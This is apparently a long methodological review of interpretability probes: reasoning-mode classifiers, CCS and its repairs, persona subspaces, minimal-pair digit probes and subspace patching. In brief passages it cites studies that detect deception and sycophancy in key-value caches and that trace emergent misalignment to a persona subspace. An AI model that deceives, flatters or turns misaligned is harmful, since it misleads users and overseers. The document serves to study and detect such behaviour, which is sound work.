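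The summary features could also be responsible. Many are nonlinear functions of the activations, so groups that are linearly separable in the activations may not be separable in the features. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) used linear probes to decode several annotated reasoning behaviours, including confidence calibration, from the hidden states of two Qwen3-4B models. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that representations of instructions were also linearly separable, although their effects on the model combined nonlinearly. Neither paper used the five modes, but both results make it risky to conclude from the post that linear probes generally can't detect ways of reasoning.

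A nonlinear map is also harder to interpret when it succeeds. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses only linear probes, to avoid attributing a more powerful probe's own computation to the representation. The network in the post might likewise combine several features into a mode that none of them represents on its own.

### What holding out topics controls for

The author trained the same kind of contrastive projection on each of three inputs and tested it on held-out topics. All texts about a held-out topic go in the test set, and the projection is trained on the other topics. A projection that has learned only what texts about bicycles have in common therefore won't help with texts about the sky.

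| Input to the projection | Accuracy on held-out topics | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 78% | Positive |
| Sentence embeddings of the output | 48% | Negative |
| Word counts of the output | 14% | Not given |

The low score for word counts mainly reflects overfitting. The projection classified every training text correctly but scored 86 points lower on the test texts, below the 20% expected from guessing. The earlier classifier had reached 68% with word counts, also on held-out topics according to the author, so the words contain information about the mode that this projection failed to extract. The 68% is therefore a better estimate of how well the mode can be identified from the text alone, and it reduces the advantage of the internal features from 64 points to about 10.

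Even those 10 points may be an overestimate. The author had picked out the attention and cache features as the best by comparing groups of features on the same texts, which can inflate the later score unless the choice is repeated inside each training set. The sentence embeddings came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model, so a reader of the text might do better than their 48%.

Because every topic appears in every mode, the topic alone can't predict the mode. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without this balance. Its deductive problems came from one benchmark, its inductive problems from a second and its abductive problems (finding the best explanation) from a third, with 250 of each. Linear probes on Qwen3-14B's activations separated the three kinds with 100% accuracy at layer 32. But a probe for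 the source benchmark also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels were identical.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever the source, the number of answer options and the response length could predict about the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, though they acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal. Their conclusion is too strong because the reasoning labels match the sources exactly. Removing the source also removes the label, so a linear probe would fail even if the model had used three different procedures. Their data can't show whether the separation came from format or reasoning, whereas the crossed design of the LessWrong experiment at least rules out topic as the explanation.

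If each mode has one system prompt, the crossed design uses the same five prompts in training and testing. The features may then reflect the prompts' wording, which the probe could use to distinguish the modes. A stricter test would hold out wordings of the instruction as well as topics.

A comparison between runs comes closest to this. When the author applied networks trained on one run to another run with different prompts, 76% of pedagogical texts matched the socratic mode, 85% of dialectical texts matched the deliberative mode and 51% of associative texts matched the analogical mode. The author suggests that pedagogical and socratic reasoning share the operation of asking questions. Asking questions could also be a shared habit of style, particularly since the earlier run had no format control.

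### Is the signal orthogonal to content?

"Semantic content" in the post's title covers more than the topic. An explanation of cycling by analogy may discuss walking a tightrope, while a dialectical one sets out two opposing views, so their content differs even though the topic is the same. A map whose output doesn't depend on the topic can still detect the mode from such differences. This may be why the analogical mode was the easiest to recognise, with 100% accuracy and a silhouette of 0.939.

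To support the claim of orthogonality, the author tried to predict each of the 366 internal features from the text with ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The median R² was −1.11, and R² was negative for 363 features. The author calls these features "anti-predicted" and takes the result to confirm that the text and the internal features measure different things.

A negative R² means only that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Let r be the correlation between predictions and true values, and let q be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values. If both have the same mean, then

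R² = 2rq − q²

With r = 0.4 and q = 1.53, R² is −1.11. The predictions are far too spread out, as overfitted predictions often are, but they still contain information about the feature. If the text had nothing to do with a feature, a well-regularised regression would predict values close to the average and score near zero. A score of −1.11 is therefore better evidence that the regression was badly fitted than that the feature is independent of the text.

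The author also added the sentence embeddings to the internal features, which corrected five classifications and introduced four errors. McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the texts where only one of them is right, gave p = 1.000. But with nine such texts, only a split of 8 to 1 or more extreme would have been significant at the 5% level. Adding the embeddings also wouldn't help if they merely repeated what the internal features already contained, so the test can't distinguish redundant information from unrelated information.

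The most direct measurement in the post is evidence against its title. A footnote reports that distances between texts in the internal features correlated at 0.40 with distances in meaning, and that topic explained more of the variation than mode did. The post therefore claims orthogonality only for the subspace that remains after the contrastive projection has removed the directions dominated by topic. But if the training pairs share a mode and differ in topic, the absence of topic information in that subspace would partly result from training. The result would then show that a map can separate mode from topic in these texts, which is useful, but not that the model itself separates them.

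### The prompt-swap test

The classifier might also have detected the system prompt, since the key–value cache still holds a trace of it while the model writes. To check, the author kept the socratic system prompt but used the user's message to request linear prose, and the model complied. A classifier using the internal features scored 50%, which is chance, at distinguishing these texts from ordinary linear ones. The author concludes that the features reflect what the model did rather than the instructions in the system prompt.

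A score of 50% is weak evidence that two groups are the same. If the test had 20 texts, 10 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 30% to 70%. A classifier whose true accuracy was 65% would score 50% or less on that test about one time in eight. To support the claim that the groups are the same, the author would need a larger sample and would have to decide in advance how big a difference would matter.

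The test changed both the instruction and the execution. In the swapped condition, the most recent instruction was to write linearly, and the model did so. The features could therefore reflect the instruction, the writing or the reasoning behind it. The socratic texts from the main experiment make the instruction a more plausible explanation. Claude judged two thirds of them to be linear, but the classifier labelled about 65% of them correctly, so it must have called some linear-looking texts socratic. Those texts had a socratic instruction and no later one to override it. One way to separate the explanations would be to feed the model exactly the same text after different instructions, so that the wording could not cause any difference in the features.

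### Replies and related experiments

One commenter objected that the author seemed to have trained a classifier to distinguish kinds of prompt, and that such a classifier couldn't identify anything independent of meaning. The author replied by citing the held-out topics, the swap test and the poor results of the text-based methods on socratic texts. There is no known independent replication. The author plans to repeat the experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters and warns that a failure there would be hard to interpret, because the features might need redesigning for each model.

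Two unreviewed studies of the key–value cache are relevant to output length, a confound that the post doesn't address. Edrington, Lyra and Watson report that different "cognitive modes" leave distinct patterns in the caches of 16 models. After correcting for token count, they could detect states such as deception and sycophancy within a model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.995.

*Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* shows how such a correction can mislead. The study compared system prompts that asked three models to adopt a persona more or less strongly. After a standard correction for length, 9 of 16 comparisons remained significant, but every AUROC fell below 0.55 when the analysis let the effect of length differ between groups. If a cache feature grows by 1 per token in linear texts and 2 in socratic texts, subtracting a common slope of 1.5 leaves −50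 for a linear text of 100 tokens and +50 for a socratic text of the same length, so the groups still look perfectly separate.

The more flexible correction needs the group labels, so it can also remove real differences, as the regression by Sahoo and colleagues can. In a separate analysis, one feature of the cache's shape still changed steadily with the strength of the persona. A simpler safeguard for the five reasoning modes would be to compare texts of equal length, or to measure the features over the same number of tokens in each text.

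## Subtracting matched pairs: truth, persona and arithmetic

In the experiment on ways of reasoning, the instruction and the text changed together, so the features could have reflected either. Matched pairs reduce this problem. The researcher keeps the input nearly fixed, changes one property and subtracts one activation from the other, so most of what identifies the input cancels. Researchers have used this method to look for truth, persona and the digits in arithmetic problems.

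### What cancels and what remains

Suppose a property a has two values, +1 and −1, and write the activation for input i as

x(i, a) = u(i) + v(a) + m(i, a)

Here u depends only on the input, v only on the property, and m on the combination of the two. The difference within a matched pair is

x(i, +1) − x(i, −1) = [v(+1) − v(−1)] + [m(i, +1) − m(i, −1)]

The term u(i) cancels, however large it is. If the interaction term m is zero, every pair gives the same difference. In the earlier example, the sum of 47 and 25 had the activation (3, 1) and its comparison had (3, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). For 38 and 16, the difference is (−3, 1) − (−3, −1), which is also (0, 2).

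If we add a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, the differences become (0, 2, 6) and (0, 2, −6). Their average, (0, 2, 0), still points along the operation axis. But the differences vary only along the third axis, where the sign shows which numbers the prompt contained. Centring them and finding the direction of greatest variation therefore recovers input identity again.

Subtraction also fails to isolate a property if other properties change with it. "47 + 25 =" and "Larger of 47 and 25:" differ in their operation, their wording and their last token, and v contains the effects of all three. Averaging over more numbers doesn't separate these effects, because the three always change together.

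*Contrastive Projection* gives three rules for choosing better pairs. The method multiplies the difference by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, "The hot dog was" minus "The cold dog was" gives words such as "fried" and "crispy".

- Start both prompts with the same text. At layer 8, the first token's activation is about twenty times as long as the others, so a trivial difference there can swamp the one of interest. Lowercasing the first "The" in only one of the hot-dog prompts moved the best food word from rank 3 to rank 12 at layer 20.
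- Match the token where the activation is taken. A prompt about reading a novel and one about watching a lecture gave "novels" and "lectures" when both ended in "dull". When one ended in "boring" instead, the difference at layer 1 was about ten times as long, and the list filled with word endings such as "ly" and "ers".
- Match the predicted next token. After "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is" in both cases, and the difference gives words about places and money. One token later the predictions differ, and the difference gives answers such as "Tokyo" and "yen".

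The last rule is hard to follow in arithmetic. Since 47 + 25 and 47 − 25 have different answers, a difference taken just before the answer contains the answers as well as any trace of the operation. Pairs such as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 avoid this, but there are very few of them.

When a pair differs in several ways, one can average the differences over several partners. To isolate edibility, *Contrastive Projection* compares "hot dog" with "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog". Anger, size and being a pet vary between the partners, so they tend to average out. With N partners, differences that are unrelated to one another shrink by a factor of √N, but a difference that all the partners share does not shrink. All three partners describe living animals, for example, so the average cannot separate being edible from not being alive.

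### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses matched pairs to look for a model's representation of truth. In a typical pair, the same film review appears twice, once followed by the claim that its sentiment is "positive" and once by the claim that it is "negative". One of the two claims is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

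The probe is a single vector θ. It gives an activation x the probability p = σ(θ·x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let p₊ be the probability for the prompt ending in "positive" and p₋ the one for the prompt ending in "negative". In the original form, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give it, the loss for a pair is

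L = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one probability is near zero. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. When both probabilities are 0.5, the consistency loss is zero but the confidence loss is 0.25.

Before training, the researcher normalises the "positive" and "negative" prompts separately, subtracting each group's own mean. Otherwise, the probe could get a low loss by detecting which answer word the prompt ends with. Even a successful probe has an arbitrary sign, because the loss doesn't determine which end of θ means "true". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* picks the sign that gives the better AUROC, which requires some labels.

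Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in 2023 that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. The questions can be divided into two groups in any way, such as by whether a review mentions the lead actor. If p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other, every pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so the loss is zero. CCS classifies a question by averaging p₊ with 1 − p₋, which gives back the same two groups.

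They also proved that for any probe and any classification, some probe has the same loss as the first and produces that classification. This is because swapping p₊ and p₋ for a single question reverses its classification without changing either term of the loss.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can represent them. A linear map on real activations is far more limited, so CCS might still find truth in practice. If it does, that is because of how the model arranges its activations and how the probe is trained, rather than the logic of the loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that simply clustering the differences did about as well as CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and gave much less variable results.

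### The random-word failure and its repair

To test whether linear probes find other features in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" to both prompts in half the pairs and "shed" to both in the other half. CCS often produced a classifier for the added word instead of the sentiment.

The discussion under the researchers' post explains how a probe can detect the extra word through its interaction with the answer word. A plain banana detector would give both members of a pair the same probability, because they contain the same extra word. Its loss would be 2 if it gave 1 to both, and 1 if it gave 0 to both. Let a be +1 for the answer word "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let b be +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". The product ab changes sign within each pair, so a probe that reads it can have a low loss. For the "positive" prompt, ab equals b, so it shows whether the extra word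 is "banana". Normalising the two groups removes a but leaves ab.

This requires the model to represent the combination along a separate direction, and Laurito and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models do this. The product ab corresponds to the third coordinate in the worked example.

Truth has the same form in these prompts. If s is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the completed prompt is true when sa = +1. Like ab, sa is the product of the answer word and something fixed within the pair. Nothing in the pairs makes CCS favour one product over the other, so which one it finds depends on which varies more.

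Cluster-Norm, the repair by Laurito and colleagues, averages the two activations in each pair, clusters the averages, and normalises the "positive" and "negative" prompts separately within each cluster. If one cluster contains only the banana pairs, b is constant there and ab is the same as a, so normalisation removes both. Truth remains because each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

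The test used film reviews and Mistral-7B. The stated opinion came from a fictional character, Alice, whose view of each film was random. The "top component" method in the table skips the CCS loss and takes the direction along which the normalised differences vary most.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Top component | Top component with Cluster-Norm | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
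| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Chance is about 0.5, so Cluster-Norm recovers much of the lost accuracy but stays well below the supervised probe. It made almost no difference in a third experiment, where the wording of the instructions changed the results. CCS scored 0.66 with a plain question and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With Cluster-Norm, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76.

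The method assumes that the average of a pair contains nothing related to the property of interest. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs further study. It could fail here because both prompts contain the same review, so their average probably contains the review's sentiment, s. If the clusters followed s, truth would equal a or −a within each cluster, and the normalisation would remove it.

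### Contrast consistency as an eigenvalue problem

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) asked why CCS needs both terms of its loss. When they trained probes on Llama-2-7b with the consistency term alone, accuracy fell from 93% to 67% on Amazon reviews and from 99% to 70% on statements about cities. With the confidence term alone, accuracy was 94% and 98%. The confidence term is usually explained as a way to stop the probe from answering 0.5 for everything, but preventing that in other ways did not restore the lost accuracy.

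Their explanation is that a direction along which activations hardly vary gives probabilities near 0.5 for every prompt. The two probabilities in each pair then add up to about 1, but only because the probe has detected nothing. The confidence term steers the probe away from such directions and towards those with high variance. They argue that a direction's consistency should be judged relative to its overall variation.

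This goal has an exact solution. Let the rows of X₊ and X₋ be the normalised activations of the two groups, with partners in the same row. For a unit vector n, compare the squared length of the partners' summed projections with the squared lengths of the separate projections. The difference is

Σᵢ (n·xᵢ₊ + n·xᵢ₋)² − Σᵢ [ (n·xᵢ₊)² + (n·xᵢ₋)² ] = 2 Σᵢ (n·xᵢ₊)(n·xᵢ₋)

It is most negative when partners have large projections of opposite sign. The best n is the eigenvector of X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊ with the lowest eigenvalue. Starting from the partners' differences instead of their sums gives the same eigenvectors in the opposite order. The result does not depend on random starting weights, whereas CCS can give different answers on different runs.

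| Data and token | CCS, lowest to highest of 30 runs | CCS, median | Top component | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer word | 94–94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92–93% | 93% | 53% | 93% |
| Cities, full stop | 98–99% | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| SNLI, answer word | 49–90% | 86% | 77% | 82% |
| COPA, answer word | 51–68% | 55% | 54% | 53% |

The new method matches CCS where CCS is reliable. Its scores fall within the range of the CCS runs on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top-component method does badly on both full-stop tests in the table, and it scored 56% at the full stop on a third dataset, "comparisons". CCS never scored below 92% on these three tests. The top-component method probably fails there because it picks a direction with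 high overall variance instead of one that separates partners.

The eigenvalues also show whether the pairs isolate a single property. One eigenvalue clearly stands out for Amazon reviews, and two do for COPA. Schouten and Bloem looked at the COPA examples with the most extreme values along the first eigenvector and found that it tracked sentiment. For the premise that a host served dinner, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The two choices in a COPA question often differ in mood as well as plausibility. The second eigenvector predicted the right choice 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run, but someone without labels would still have to work out which eigenvector to use.

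Researchers can also vary two properties on purpose. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether they would be true with any negation removed, and the third by whether they contained a negation.

### The most salient feature tends to win

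In February 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested CCS, the top-component method and several others on more realistic distractions. The methods used Llama 3.1 8B to tell correct from incorrect solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When the prompt reported that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

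Two other datasets contained competing features from the start. The prompt for LIAR, a collection of political claims, was about factual correctness, but nearly all the methods' predictions agreed better with each claim's political leaning. In a collection of news comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

*Three Concrete Challenges* hypothesises that these methods mainly find the most salient feature. This fits the algebra, but the paper infers that political leaning and toxicity are more salient from the same results that their salience is supposed to explain. Measuring how much the normalised differences vary along each feature's direction would test salience independently. The problem isn't specific to subtraction, since methods that only prompted the model had it too.

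CCS did as well or better when every solution in the training set was incorrect as it did with a balanced set, which doesn't fit the algebra. If every solution is incorrect, every prompt that calls its solution correct is false, and every prompt that calls it incorrect is true. Truth then coincides with the answer word, so normalisation should remove it. When every solution was correct, CCS did significantly worse, as expected.

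### One response, two personas

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) investigated why training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly in general, and whether the frozen model already had a structure that could explain this. To study personas, Nadaf had a model read identical text after two different instructions.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, first wrote a response under a neutral system prompt. It then read the response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. A check on the token identifiers confirmed that the response was byte-identical both times. Nadaf subtracted one reading's activations from the other's, averaged the difference over the response's tokens and collected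 these averages from many pairs. For each of four domains, including code and sports, the four directions that captured most of these differences formed a rank-4 subspace.

To compare two subspaces of rank k, let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. The overlap is

(1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces of rank 4 it averages 4/5120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces of different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times as high, and the six pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545.

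Nadaf built subspaces for style and topic in the same way, with the same number of descriptions, and combined the domains into a shared rank-8 core for each type of contrast.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Persona subspaces of different domains | 0.513 |
| Style subspaces of different domains | 0.801 |
| Persona core and style core | 0.182 |
| Persona core and topic core | 0.097 |

Style was even more consistent across domains than persona. Nadaf's explanation is that formal and casual language differ in much the same way in medicine as in code. The persona core is mostly separate from the style core, with 82% of it lying outside, but the two aren't perpendicular.

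The random baseline is too easy to beat. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated contrasts from the same model will probably overlap more than random subspaces do. In the table, even persona and topic have an overlap of 0.097, about 60 times that of random rank-8 subspaces. Measured against that overlap, the persona subspaces agree about five times as well as one might expect from unrelated contrasts, which is still substantial but much less striking than 657.

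Using an identical response removes its wording, length and topic from the difference, but not the wording of the system prompt. The model can carry information about the word "reckless" forward to the response tokens, and if similar descriptions appear in every domain, that information would be shared across domains too. The style contrast only partly controls for this, because it uses different descriptions. Holding out descriptions as well as domains would be a stricter test. All the measurements come from one model.

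### A digit that standard probes miss

The arithmetic case tests how much difference subtraction makes when the property is only a small part of the activation. Merin (2026), in *Present but Hard to Read*, took GSM8K questions and made copies that differed only in the last digit of one number. This gave 137 families of ten copies each, from 77 questions. Each prompt began with four solved examples and ended with "Answer:", and the probes had to recover the changed digit from the activation of the last token. With ten possible digits, chance accuracy is 0.10.

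The standard probe is a linear classifier applied to one prompt at a time. The minimal-pair probe is the same classifier, but Merin first subtracts the ten copies' average activation from each copy's activation. This extends subtraction from two inputs to ten and cancels everything the copies have in common. Both probes use the correct digits as labels, and Merin tested both on questions from templates held out of training.

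In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the standard probe scored 0.12 to 0.14, depending on the layer, and the minimal-pair probe scored 0.75 to 0.98. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same 24 layers up to four times, the standard probe scored 0.15 to 0.23 and the minimal-pair probe 0.92 to 0.97. Both models represented the digit in a form that different questions share, but the standard probe could hardly read it.

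To find out why, Merin measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the activation's variance across digits divided by its variance between questions. It did this within the nine-dimensional subspace spanned by the centred average activations for the ten digits. In Qwen, Merin also replaced the digit with random words or added random noise to its input embedding, for comparison.

| Change | Signal-to-noise ratio | Standard probe | Minimal-pair probe |
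|---|---|---|---|
| Another digit | 0.0009–0.0037 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.75–0.98 |
| A random word | 0.011–0.205 | 0.24–0.74 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.0001–0.0010 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.76–0.99 |

Even at its strongest, the digit explains less than 1/200 as much variance as the differences between questions do. Subtracting the family average removes those differences and makes the small signal readable.

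Another possible explanation was that the digit lies along directions where questions vary unusually widely. To test this, Merin shuffled the digit labels within each family and fitted a new subspace to them. The shuffled labels are meaningless, so this subspace can't contain a shared code for the digits. Yet questions varied along it about as much as along the real digit subspace, with a ratio of 1.01 in Qwen and 0.83 in Ouro. Questions therefore vary a lot along the digit's directions, but no more than along those of other small changes to a prompt. The digit's signal is hard to read mainly because it is small. In a larger Ouro model, however, questions varied less along a random word's directions than along a digit's, so signal size may not explain every difference in readability.

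More training data helped only partly. With 5,249 different questions, the best single-prompt probe reached 0.19 in Qwen and 0.36 in Ouro. Part of the gap comes from the task itself, because the minimal-pair probe is given the other versions of the test question. That probe shows that a digit is present, but it can't be used to identify the digit from a single new prompt.

### Copied or computed?

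Recovering a digit with a probe is not evidence that the model did arithmetic with it. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 benches to the problems and changed the last digit of that number instead. In Ouro, the minimal-pair probe recovered the digit with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy. It did equally well with a colour word in the same sentence, so the position where the answer begins contains traces of words that the model doesn't need.

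Such traces can make a copied value look computed. If a problem contains the digits a and b and everything else stays fixed, a probe can read any function of a alone from a copy of a. To avoid this, Merin varies several digits together and probes for a combination, such as the remainder of a + b after division by 5. If the activation is only the sum of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b, a linear probe can be no more accurate on it than on explicit codes for the two digits. The probe's accuracy on those codes is the copy ceiling, and only accuracy above it shows that the model has combined the digits.

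In terms of the earlier algebra, Merin is looking for an interaction. The kind of term that misled CCS is here the evidence of computation. A second subtraction isolates it:

x(a, b) − x(a′, b) − x(a, b′) + x(a′, b′)

Everything that depends on only one of the digits cancels, along with the rest of the prompt.

An interaction still doesn't show that the model computed the sum. When Ouro read questions of the form "What is A plus B?", the probe decoded a + b at 0.372 above the copy ceiling before the model had begun its answer. But it decoded a − b, which the answer didn't require, at 0.463 above the ceiling. Merin calls this generic mixing, meaning that the activation combines the digits in a way that makes many functions of them readable.

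Merin therefore compares the needed combination with its alternatives and then changes the operation. In one set of word problems, a girl has a stickers, receives b more and uses c, so the answer is a + b − c. In the other, someone takes b of her stickers instead, so the answer is a − b − c. The model never writes the intermediate value. The table shows how far each combination was above the copy ceiling in Ouro, just before the model wrote the last digit of its answer.

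| Combination | Problems that need a + b | Problems that need a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.207 | 0.078 |
| a − b | 0.082 | 0.267 |

The needed combination is more readable than the other in both sets, by an average of 0.157. A fixed preference for sums or differences can't cause this gap, because it would help in one set and hurt in the other. But artificial activations that only mixed the inputs with the answer produced an average gap of up to 0.14. This accuracy-based comparison also failed a later check on known cases.

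Merin replaced it with a measure based on variance, which again followed the operation, but the effect was small. On problems that need the sum, a + b explained 0.6% of the variance left after removing the copied digits and the answer's digit, and a − b explained 0.4%. Random functions of the digits explained 0.1% on average. No probe can show whether the model computed a + b first or added c back to the finished answer, because (a + b − c) + c equals a + b.

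### How subtraction compares with InfoNCE

A matched pair is more like an anchor and a hard negative than an anchor and a positive. "47 + 25 =" and the comparison of 47 and 25 use the same numbers but different operations, so a probe trained to find the operation should push them apart.

For the four activations in the worked example, X₊ holds the two additions and X₋ holds the comparisons of the same numbers. The matrix X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊ has 36 on the identity axis, −4 on the operation axis and zero elsewhere. The eigenvalue method takes the direction with the most negative eigenvalue, which is the operation axis. A linear InfoNCE probe that used the same pairs as positives would keep the identity axis, because partners are positively correlated along it. The same pairs can therefore give either subspace, depending on whether the method selects for agreement or disagreement between partners.

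This calculation leaves out CCS's separate normalisation of each group. That step would remove the operation, because all the additions are in the same group. It would not remove truth, because the true prompt sometimes ends in "positive" and sometimes in "negative".

| Method | What the researcher must know | What it discards | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | The two prompts have opposite truth values | What both prompts share, and the average effect of the answer word | Any other property that flips within pairs |
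| Persona subtraction | Which system prompt describes which persona | The response itself | The wording of the system prompts |
| Minimal-pair probe | The digit in each copy | Everything common to the ten copies | Copies of the digit and anything that depends on it |
| InfoNCE with same-operation pairs | Two different prompts need the same operation | Properties that partners share no more often than chance | Any other property that partners share |

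Subtraction needs a counterpart for every input that differs only in the chosen property. InfoNCE can pair two unrelated problems if the researcher knows they share an operation, but the problems must be varied enough that they rarely share other properties. Subtraction also discards any computation that both members of a pair require. Merin's ten copies of a question all require the same operations, so subtracting their average removes whatever those operations add equally to each activation and leaves the effect of changing the digit. A positive pair that shares an operation would instead preserve a trace of that operation, provided that some of the negatives lack it.

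A practical advantage of InfoNCE is that its matrix W can be applied to a single new prompt. Merin's results suggest that this may not be enough to detect a small signal. A decoder built from the digit averages found with the minimal pairs still scored only 0.12 to 0.14 on single prompts in Qwen, even though it accounted for how questions vary. A contrastive probe could fail for the same reason, so a low retrieval score on single prompts would be weak evidence that a value is absent. Repeating the retrieval test after subtracting each family's average would show whether the value is absent or only faint.

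## Testing whether the model uses a subspace

A contrastive probe can detect an operation in new prompts even if the model ignores the directions the probe reads. If the matrices through which later components read the activation all send a direction to zero, a change along that direction can't affect the output. The contrastive loss depends only on stored activations and their pairing, not on whether the model uses a direction, and the theorem of Saurez and colleagues doesn't rule out a probe that reads ignored directions. To test whether the model uses the subspace, researchers change the activation inside it and check whether the output changes to match.

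### Patching a subspace

Patching copies part of an activation from one run of the model, the donor, into another run, the recipient. The donor activation x_d and the recipient activation x_r come from the same layer and token position.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store x_d and x_r.
2. Project the difference between them onto the subspace, using its projection matrix P.
3. Add the result to the recipient's activation, which gives x̃ = x_r + P(x_d − x_r).
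4. Let the model finish the recipient's run from x̃ and record its answer.

The patched activation has the donor's component inside the subspace and keeps the recipient's complement.

In the earlier worked example, the comparison of 47 and 25 had the activation (3, −1) and the sum of 38 and 16 had (−3, 1). We use the comparison as the recipient and the sum as the donor. If the model uses both axes, each patch should produce a different answer.

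| Part taken from the donor | Patched activation | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, −1) | 47, the larger of 47 and 25 |
| Operation axis | (3, 1) | 72, the sum of 47 and 25 |
| Identity axis | (−3, −1) | 38, the larger of 38 and 16 |
| Both axes | (−3, 1) | 54, the sum of 38 and 16 |

Patching can also reveal leakage. An answer of 54 would mean that patching the supposed operation subspace had also copied the donor's numbers. An answer of 47 would suggest that the model doesn't use the subspace at that layer and position, although the model might hold the same information elsewhere.

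The procedure works for any linear subspace, including one found contrastively. If the rows of W are independent, the projection matrix is

P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

After the patch, the probe's output for the recipient equals its output for the donor. But P does not reflect how strongly W weights each direction. If training has shrunk the weight on identity to 0.01 and left the weight on the operation at 1, the similarity scores hardly depend on identity, yet P still covers both axes in full and the patch replaces the whole activation. The researcher should drop the weakly weighted directions before computing P.

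Many experiments use a clean prompt, which lets the model do the task, and a corrupted one, which doesn't. The recovery rate is the share of the lost accuracy that a patch restores:

recovery = 100% × (A_patched − A_corrupted) / (A_clean − A_corrupted)

If a model answers 160 of 200 clean prompts correctly, 60 of the corrupted ones and 135 after patching, the recovery rate is (135 − 60)/(160 − 60), or 75%. The rate is negative if patching reduces the number of correct answers. It is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close, because a few different answers can then change it substantially.

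### A subspace for tasks learned from examples

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this test in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* to study how a frozen model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A typical prompt lists twelve countries with their capitals and then asks about another country. They model this learning as linear regression in which tasks differ along only a few directions, and prove that the prediction splits into a regression on those directions and a leakage term. They don't claim the proof covers real transformers, so the case for a task subspace in a language model depends on the patching.

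The data came from CounterFact, a collection of facts. They covered 34 relations, such as country to capital, with 90 held-out queries for each. The corrupted prompts kept the format and length but broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. In Llama-3-8B, patching the last token's whole activation had almost no effect before layer 15 and a strong effect after layer 21. Tang and colleagues chose layer 30, near the end of the model's 32 layers.

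They found the subspace without contrastive training. For each clean prompt, they took the activation and the unembedding vector for the first token of the correct answer. They computed the covariance between the two sets of vectors and kept the activation directions that accounted for 98% of it. The resulting subspace had 68 to 73 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 45 of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The table gives accuracy, with the recovery rate in brackets. In the French task, the examples translate English words into French and the competing prompt translates them into Spanish.

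| Prompt or patch | Llama, facts | Qwen, facts | Llama, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or competing prompt | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Clean prompt | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Whole activation patched | 65.5% (98.1%) | 57.0% (100%) | 52.6% (72.0%) |
| Subspace patched | 60.5% (78.8%) | 53.0% (83.7%) | 29.6% (40.5%) |
| Complement patched | 40.0% (0%) | 21.0% (−47%) | 0.7% (1.0%) |

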